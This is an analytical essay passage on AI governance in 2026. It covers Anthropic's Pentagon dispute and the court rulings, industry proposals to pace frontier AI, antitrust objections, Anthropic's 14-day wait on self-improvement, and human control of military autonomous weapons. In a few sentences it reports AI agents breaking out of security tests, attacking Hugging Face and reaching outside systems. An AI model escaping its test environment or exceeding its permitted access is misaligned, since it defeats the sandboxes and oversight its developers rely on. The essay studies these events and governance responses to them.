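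Anthropic's policy allows the same reasoning, which it calls *marginal risk analysis*, but makes it harder to use. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report that contains it. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with those of its competitors, which outsiders could then check.

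Companies have also made promises together. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen of them agreed to eight voluntary commitments drawn up by the White House, such as testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

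A company with a zero here may still have kept its commitment, because it may have strong security and keep the details private. But other companies couldn't tell whether it had, and cooperation in an assurance game depends on what each side can see of the other. The commitments set no penalties and reserved no decisions for people.

### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The dispute with the Pentagon did concern such a decision. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how it began, mostly from undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them many uses that it forbade to ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The military gave the company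 a top-secret clearance while those terms were in force, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei gave mainly practical reasons. He wrote to officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake would be, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. His objection to autonomous weapons was partly about the quality of current models, so a better model could remove it without anyone breaking a promise.

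The two sides exchanged draft contract language from December until March. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, so the demand now applied to the whole industry. On 23 February, Axios reported that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted that standard for its Grok model on classified systems.

Hegseth met Amodei the next day. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions, which would mean treating Claude as essential to national security rather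 than as a danger to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. On the afternoon of the 27th, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

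### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company shared Anthropic's objections to mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had agreed to respect them. The contract language OpenAI published is considerably weaker than what Anthropic had asked for.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Many military uses, with exceptions | All lawful purposes |
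| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | At first, compliance with existing law; after an amendment days later, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies |
| Means of enforcement | The contract alone | The contract, cloud-only access, OpenAI's own safety software and OpenAI staff with security clearances |

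Anthropic's clause on weapons applies whatever the law permits, while OpenAI's applies only where another rule already requires human control. The Pentagon writes many of those rules. If they allowed a weapon to select and attack targets on its own, OpenAI's clause would not prohibit it. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it signed, so later changes could not loosen the terms. Even then, the Pentagon would have chosen the level at which the limit was fixed.

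OpenAI may have the better arrangement for enforcement. Anthropic's limit was purely contractual. The court found that the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it. Even if the military had signed Anthropic's terms, a breach could have gone unnoticed for years. OpenAI runs its models in the cloud on its own terms and can at least build in refusals. But Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater", according to press reports cited in the court's order.

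Altman admitted within days that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI negotiated the stronger wording on surveillance. Public criticism thus improved one of the two limits after the contract had gone to a more accommodating supplier. The weapons clause still depended on Pentagon policy.

### Two courts, two answers

The government had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public. Officials had shown no sign of distrust during two years under the same restrictions. On 4 March, after Hegseth had signed the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official wrote to Amodei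 that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation under the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a contained financial harm to one company against judges managing the supply of vital technology during a war. On 25 September, it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority held that the military had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work.

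This fear is harder to dismiss than the government's original claim that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation, which the evidence in California contradicted. Developers do shape what their models will refuse, and customers can't fully inspect the result. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the judges at the May hearing called the technology unpredictable and a "black box". But the government admitted in California that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other companies' models. Anthropic stood out because it had said which tasks it objected to. This kind of customer may trust a supplier with firm convictions about limits less than one that has none or keeps them quiet.

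On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

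Even a complete victory in court would not restore the limit, because courts can protect a company from retaliation but cannot make a customer accept its terms. Under the California judgment, the Pentagon may still choose whichever AI vendor it likes.

### Replacement and punishment

A company's refusal limits what a customer does only if the customer can't get the same thing elsewhere. When there are several suppliers, the least reluctant one determines what the customer can do, as in the unilateralist's curse. Hegseth's remark about other vendors shows that he understood this, and the agreements with xAI and OpenAI confirmed that he had alternatives.

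Replacement takes time, though, and is harder when the product is better. Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out, which it would not have needed if the models had been interchangeable. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with unusual abilities in cybersecurity. Senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to use it, only weeks after the president had said the government would never do business with Anthropic again. A supplier whose product is clearly ahead can impose more limits before customers replace it. A company that wants limits therefore has a reason to race for the lead, which is uncomfortable for anyone who also favours pacing.

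If the Pentagon had only taken its business elsewhere, Anthropic would have lost an agreement worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court in California that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least 20 times as much. It had a reason to estimate high, and the court's early order prevented much of the damage. Still, one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it.

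In a repeated game, punishing defectors sustains restraint. The Pentagon's measures instead penalized the company that held back, which raised *l*, the loss from restraining oneself alone, and every other supplier could see by how much. Trade associations of government contractors told the court that their members feared similar treatment. A company willing to give up one contract to keep a limit might drop the limit if keeping it also risked its business with every military contractor.

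The government has a stronger case for replacing Anthropic than for punishing it. Hegseth argued that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the armed forces fight, and Anthropic did claim some say over that by writing limits into its contracts. A Pentagon official added that the company had expected the military to call it in real time to request exceptions, but the court found no evidence that it sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. Either way, the military could meet Hegseth's objection by buying from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

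### What restraint earned

Anthropic's refusal attracted users. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store the day after the ban, and the research firm Sensor Tower estimated that removals of ChatGPT from American phones were 295% higher that day than the day before. Such increases start from a low base and can fade quickly, so they don't show how much lasting revenue the company gained. Consumers rewarded Anthropic when it held to its weapons limit in public and was visibly harmed for doing so, but hardly any had noticed the clause before, though it had been in the company's terms for as long as the military had used Claude.

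That publicity also contributed to the punishment. The US District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that the government had acted because of Anthropic's public statements and might well have made a deal in private. A company in this position can't easily benefit from its restraint without provoking the customer it is refusing.

Employees may be a steadier source of pressure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He calls this a race to the top and considers the effect very strong. But he is describing his own company's strategy and gives no figures.

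The Pentagon dispute offers some independent support. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief for Anthropic in their personal capacities, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics, resigned over her company's agreement. Skilled researchers are scarce, and a company that offends them may lose them. But OpenAI kept the contract, and neither the brief nor the resignation changed its clause on weapons.

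Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the November pause, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have been relieved that the company was dealing with a safety problem, or they may have expected the delay to be short. Nolan also reports mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest ally. That community's approval had been one of the rewards for restraint, and a company that revises its promises can lose it even while holding back more than those promises require.

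## Can rival AI companies hold back together?

Between June and November 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies began to argue publicly that they should all slow down. Nearly everything they proposed and did concerned pacing, so it shows only whether rivals can hold back together, not whether they would keep decisions away from AI. The one step that does limit AI authority came on 30 November, when Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, before letting it help improve later ones.

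### A conditional offer and a day of agreement

In early June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic reported that Claude, the company's own model, was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic adopted, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They thought this was leading towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors. They favoured a pause in AI development, but only if several well-funded labs in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions.

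The offer suited an assurance game, but American companies could not have met its terms by themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, thought a joint pause unlikely while three of the main labs were preparing to go public. Anthropic had filed its paperwork the week before. If nobody was likely to accept the offer, making it carried little risk.

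In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, but none of them promised to slow down.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the statement because it would help establish *common knowledge* that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. This can matter in an assurance game because a company that privately favours restraint will still race if it thinks no other company does.

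By September company leaders were discussing it too. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that labs might have to slow down as AI automated more research and monitoring became less reliable. Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals at a staff meeting.

On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the essay appeared at 10 a.m. in New York and that Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and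 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m.

None of these endorsements included a date or size for the slowdown. Berkowitz also pointed out that the companies had reasons to sound cautious that day. Congressional elections were 51 days away, AI had become unpopular, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Executives who feared a ban would have called for a milder slowdown whether or not they meant to carry it out.

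Altman later explained that progress would remain rapid but should be "slower than it otherwise could be". A company can easily claim to have met that standard, because nobody can observe how fast it would otherwise have gone.

### Who stayed out

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. But several senior Meta researchers had signed the July statement, and in November Meta's Alexandr Wang opposed handing society over to AI. We therefore cannot infer from Meta's refusal to slow development whether it would refuse an agreement on authority.

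Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also dissented, as Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. He and Amodei had long disagreed about China and open-source AI. Nvidia could also lose sales from a slowdown or from the stricter chip export controls that Amodei wants.

President Trump also pushed back, and Parekh writes that Washington called the whole thing a hoax. The White House didn't want to lose its edge over China, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). It later took some smaller steps, neither of which requires anyone to slow down. Amodei praised it for moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and for an accord that encouraged companies to let in outside evaluators.

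David Sacks, a former Trump official, spent 12 September promoting the argument that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were either an election stunt or a bid for *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that favour the companies they are meant to restrain. This test of sincerity is fair but harsh, because a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first.

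Berkowitz saw no similar change of mind in China. The Chinese authorities also had reason to distrust Amodei's proposal, under which China would slow down and coordinate on safety while the United States continued trying to keep it behind by limiting chip exports.

### The lead over China as a budget

Amodei wrote that, under his proposal, democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, he argued, Chinese projects will overtake them and create a serious national security risk. In November he estimated that the American lead was rarely more than six to twelve months.

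If every American lab stopped for six weeks while Chinese labs carried on, the pause would use up 23% of a six-month American lead or 12% of a twelve-month one. After four or five such pauses, a six-month lead would be gone.

A slowdown can last longer than a complete stop. Suppose American labs work at 80% of their former speed while Chinese labs advance at the full former American speed. The American lead then shrinks by a fifth of a month every month, so a six-month lead lasts 30 months. If American labs were about to double their speed and agreed not to, they would keep their whole lead as long as Chinese labs' pace stayed the same. Amodei had this kind of case in mind when he argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

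The budget makes cooperation between the American companies harder because they can all estimate roughly when the lead will run out, and with it the case for restraint. In a repeated game, the threat of punishment is weaker when players know when the game will end, so each company has a reason to speed up before the others do. Because the estimate is uncertain, a company that wants to race can also claim that the lead is already gone.

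Amodei's views on a complete halt differ greatly from the offer Anthropic made in June. He wrote on 30 November that pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

### Can competitors lawfully agree to slow down?

American law is another obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide by itself to improve its product more slowly, but if competitors agree to do so, customers can sue.

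Four consumers sued on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. In *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, a proposed class action in the Northern District of California, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages. The alleged victims include people who pay for AI subscriptions, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

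Plaintiffs in such cases usually look for secret emails or meetings, but these plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports, as Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' responses as acceptance. They also quote Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed on 15 September that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They say the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

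The plaintiffs also cite the companies' caution about antitrust law as evidence against them. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman announced that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs argue that the request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without it shows intent.

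They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding by engineers because price competition would make buildings unsafe. The court held that a general claim that competition is dangerous does not excuse an agreement to restrict it.

The companies could reply that the four executives who endorsed the essay agreed on an opinion but not on a course of action. American courts don't generally treat similar behaviour by competitors as proof of an agreement, and the endorsements were vague about what anyone would do. The latest reports of the case, from late September, cover only the filing of the complaint.

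Others deny that the companies need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a "ruse" and propose ways to structure safety talks in the meantime. Altman also treated the law as no practical barrier when he declined to wait. Each company can also act without consulting anyone, by testing its models, delaying a release or restricting what its AI does.

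That argument works better for restraint a company adopts on its own than for restraint that depends on what its rivals do. To keep an assurance game at its better equilibrium, companies have to show one another that they are holding back and will continue only if the others do. A plaintiff would call a promise like "we will wait if you wait" an offer. A lawyer's safest advice is therefore to hold back without announcing it, but then rivals have no reason to do the same.

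### Agreeing on what to slow down

Even if companies could lawfully make an agreement, they would still need to decide what it limits. In October, Altman presented three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed to OpenAI's staff, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would have difficulty getting every frontier developer to accept one. The same month, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for collective action among labs, backed by government measures, and promised concrete proposals later.

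In its 30 November proposal to limit superintelligence, OpenAI wrote that the limits should change over time and that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. It pointed to *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a yardstick. A model that typically gives the actual next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower.

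A shared measure would help, and Amodei credited OpenAI with it. But scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and counts words the same way. The education writer Stephen Downes read the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that evolves can indeed keep rising, so its effect depends on who decides when to raise it.

### What the companies did

OpenAI slowed its model development in August, before any of the September declarations. In July, its AI agents had broken out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company then suspended *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical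 capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the attack and to the hacking ability of a forthcoming model.

OpenAI's new monitoring required ongoing extra computing power equal to around 20% of what the monitored activity used, according to Liu (2026) in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report by the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. OpenAI took this on when looking slow was especially risky for its business. Its revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and some of its investors were disappointed.

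OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in a closed test environment found a way to reach a public chatbot on the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped letting them use tools. The pause didn't affect ChatGPT or business customers, as Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) noted, but the company decided to abandon the training run involved and start a new one. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the stronger defences the company had in place when it resumed.

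Anthropic made comparable changes after its own models had reached outside systems during security tests. It suspended non-essential training and froze some of its training environments. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April, according to Fortune (2026). The two companies held back at about the same time, but each was responding to its own accidents rather than showing restraint towards a competitor.

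Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence, because Amodei said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it. The company postponed *pretraining* of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Separately, the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. More than 100 additional employees moved to safety work, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities. In Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

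| Step | What the company gave up | Could rivals check it? | Did a rival match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and longer on its largest run | No | Partly: Anthropic suspended some training after its own incidents |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation of its newest models while the pause lasted, and one training run | No | No known response |
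| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least six weeks on its next model | Not directly, though outside evaluators work inside the company | No known response |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Early help from each new model in capability research | Not directly, with the same exception | No known response |

Rivals had little way of confirming any of this. Liu reports suspicions that a "safety pause" could become a standard excuse for a training run that has gone badly, since outsiders can't tell the two apart. A pause caused by a shortage of computing power could look much the same. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Companies that doubt a rival has paused for safety have no reason to pause in response.

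Meanwhile, METR found in early November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). METR's evaluators had been working with the company since October. Anthropic's own AI systems had contributed to the increase.

At that pace, even if Anthropic halted completely for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at its old rate. That is 77% more than in the whole of the previous year. The actual delay also stops much less than all its work. Anthropic may well be moving more slowly than it could have, which is enough to meet Altman's definition, but it is still moving faster than it was a year ago.

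### Fourteen days without the newest model

For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though staff can use it for safety and security work. Amodei describes this wait as an experiment, not a permanent commitment, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. He recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with each other.

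While it lasts, this limit is stricter than a rule requiring approval, because the new model may not do the restricted research even if a person checks every step. But older models keep whatever authority they already have, and the new one can join them on the fifteenth day. The wait does not require anyone to approve the new model's experiments after that, so it delays delegation to each new model but sets no lasting limit.

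How much a company slows its research by waiting to use each new model depends on how much the model helps. Suppose Anthropic trains a frontier model every 90 days, and each one makes capability research 20% faster than its predecessor did. Without a wait, the company completes 108 days' worth of research per cycle, measured at the older model's speed. With a 14-day wait, it completes 105.2, a loss of 2.6%. The loss would be 11% with a 60-day wait and 17% with a 90-day wait, which would leave the company always doing its research with the previous model.

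If each new model instead doubled the speed of research, a 14-day wait would set a company back by 8%, and a 60-day wait by a third. The limit therefore sets a company back further as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when the limit matters most. Amodei does not think AI can yet build its successors without people, but expects that it could soon. Anthropic has adopted the wait while the setback is still small, as it did with its 2023 promise to pause.

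A waiting period before a new model can help build its successor would help most if the cycles of improvement became very short. An AI system that could improve itself immediately might pass through many generations before anyone understood what had changed. A 14-day wait would allow at most 26 cycles a year, even if research and training took no time. Waits of 60 and 90 days would lower the maximum to six and four. A two-week wait would prevent a runaway within days, but it would still allow a great deal of change in a year.

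The exemption for safety work is sensible, since a company might need its best model to find weaknesses in its own defences, but it also makes the limit harder to police. If the new model investigates why training runs keep failing, the results might make the next model safer, more capable or both, and a manager under pressure could honestly classify the work as safety. Anthropic also judges which models advance the frontier, so it could avoid the wait by interpreting that phrase narrowly.

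A rival would have difficulty detecting such a breach. The evidence of a model's contribution to research is in internal logs and experiments, and when a better successor appears, outsiders could not tell whether the previous model had begun helping on day 1 or day 15. The evaluators inside Anthropic are better placed to find out, if they can see how staff use the models and if they publish what they learn.

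Rivals should find the wait easier to copy than a long pause because it gives up so little. A company that matched it and later discovered that Anthropic had cheated would have lost at most 14 days of its newest model's help in each cycle. Companies could also adopt the same wait separately, without negotiations that risk an antitrust suit. But no rival is known to have done so in the first days after the announcement, and a company that thinks it is behind may be reluctant to give up even a 2.6% gain in each cycle.

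## Do militaries keep humans in charge when speed decides the outcome?

A warship's crew that waits ten seconds to approve a shot may lose the ship, while an AI company that waits two weeks to use its newest model may lose a few per cent of its research. But the value of speed varies greatly within warfare. A crew under missile attack has seconds to act, officers choosing bombing targets often have hours or days, and a government with nuclear submarines may gain almost nothing by launching faster.

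Military writers classify weapons by a person's place in the "loop" of choosing a target and attacking it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the American definitions. A *semi-autonomous* weapon, with a human "in the loop", attacks only targets that an operator has selected, though it may steer itself to them. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. A *lethal autonomous weapon*, with the human "out of the loop", needs no further intervention once someone activates it. Aghion and Tirole call the on-the-loop arrangement contingent delegation.

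### Automatic defence against missiles

For more than 40 years, warships have had weapons that can fire by themselves. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, is a radar-guided gun that finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles. Aegis, a larger system that directs a ship's longer-range missiles, lets the crew choose how much it does alone. In its most automatic setting, it fires at anything that matches criteria the crew entered beforehand.

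A ship has little time to stop a low-flying missile because the Earth's curve hides it until it is close. A radar 15 metres above the sea can first detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves when it is about 25 kilometres away. The missile arrives in 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, and in 28 seconds at 900 metres a second. Phalanx, the last defence, has a range of about 1.5 kilometres, which leaves five seconds against the slower missile and less than two against the faster one. In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a missile fired from Yemen that had come within about a mile. If the crew had needed to confirm the target first, they would probably have been too late.

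In his book *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, counted at least 30 countries with defences of this kind. These defences are widely accepted partly because their authority is narrow. American policy exempts them from the extra review that other autonomous weapons need, but only if an operator supervises them, they shoot at objects and not people, and they defend a particular place or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. An automatic gun on a ship also does no harm to an enemy who isn't attacking the ship, so rivals have little reason to respond by delegating more authority to their own machines.

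Human approval doesn't guarantee good decisions when speed decides the outcome. In July 1988, the captain of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes ordered his crew to fire at an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members told him it was descending towards the ship.

The Patriot, a land-based American air defence system, provides evidence on the other side. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the batteries operated largely automatically and that the army had trained their crews to trust the software. This approach suited defence against a heavy missile attack, but Iraq made only nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.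 Even a system that mistook only one flight in 20,000 for a missile would have fired at about two friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control.

A military can take authority back from a machine that kills friendly forces. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that mistakes give businesses a reason to keep control. Their argument applies well here because the armies that delegated authority also lost the pilots, but it applies less well when the machine kills foreign civilians.

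### Drones that lose their signal

A drone pilot usually steers by video over a radio link, and both armies in Ukraine jam each other's radios. The signal is often weakest near the target, where the drone flies low and far from its pilot. Engineers on both sides responded with software that tracks a target once the pilot has marked it on the screen, so the drone can finish the attack alone even if the link fails.

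Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, estimated in March 2025 that such guidance had raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. Humans still choose the target, so the drone remains semi-autonomous by the American definitions.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in 2025 that a Russian drone, the V2U, could go further and search for its own targets. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports activists' view that armed drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in conflict zones in a few instances but are not yet widely used. Even the simpler guidance was rare at first. Bondar found that Ukraine bought about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, or about one for every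 200 of the nearly 2 million drones its industry produced that year. The number has probably grown a great deal since.

The evidence suggests that automatic steering is becoming common, while automatic choice of targets is still unusual. Nobody outside the two armies can count the attacks in which no person chose the target. The same drone may be able to steer itself and choose its own targets, and its wreckage won't necessarily show which setting the unit used. An army that broke a voluntary limit on automatic targeting could easily go undetected until after the war.

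Jamming is one of the main reasons for armies to replace a drone's pilot with software, but they can sometimes protect the pilot's link instead. In 2024, Russia and Ukraine began flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable many kilometres long, which carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but it keeps a person in control until impact.

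There are other reasons to let a drone choose its own target. If jamming begins long before the target comes into view, the pilot never has a chance to mark it. A pilot who must choose every target can also direct only a few drones at once, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. Under those conditions, letting drones choose their targets as well as steer to them would bring another large gain, and it would take only a software update to drones the army already has.

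### Maven and the war with Iran

Commanders have more time to decide when they attack buildings, which don't move, than when they defend a ship. But they can also use AI to attack far more buildings. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects of interest. It grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. The system combines images and intelligence reports, identifies possible targets and helps officers match them to weapons.

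The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

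The two accounts may be compatible. If the software correctly displayed an old record, it worked as designed, but the strike still depended on facts that a machine presented and nobody had checked. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time, even though Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike, if any (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

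The pace of targeting doesn't settle whether that final decision was a real one. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but this average is a poor guide to how long anyone spent on each, because planners can prepare targets months before a war and many officers work at the same time. If 20 teams had divided the list and started from nothing, each would have had 29 minutes per target.

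Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in 2024 that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps aimed for a much faster pace of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. She wrote that in exercises the corps used Maven to do with about 20 people the targeting work that had taken roughly 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision, not much more than the overloaded clerk has for each of 600 payments a day.

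The most detailed account of people approving strikes at high speed comes from reporting on the war in Gaza. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in April 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

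More time alone would not be enough. If the file on the Minab school was out of date, an officer could have studied it for an hour and still approved the strike. She would have needed a recent image of the site, or someone whose job was to look for signs of civilians. And if officials ignored warnings, as the press reports claim, the military already had the information but did not act on it. A person presumably approved the strike, so a rule requiring human approval would have made no difference.

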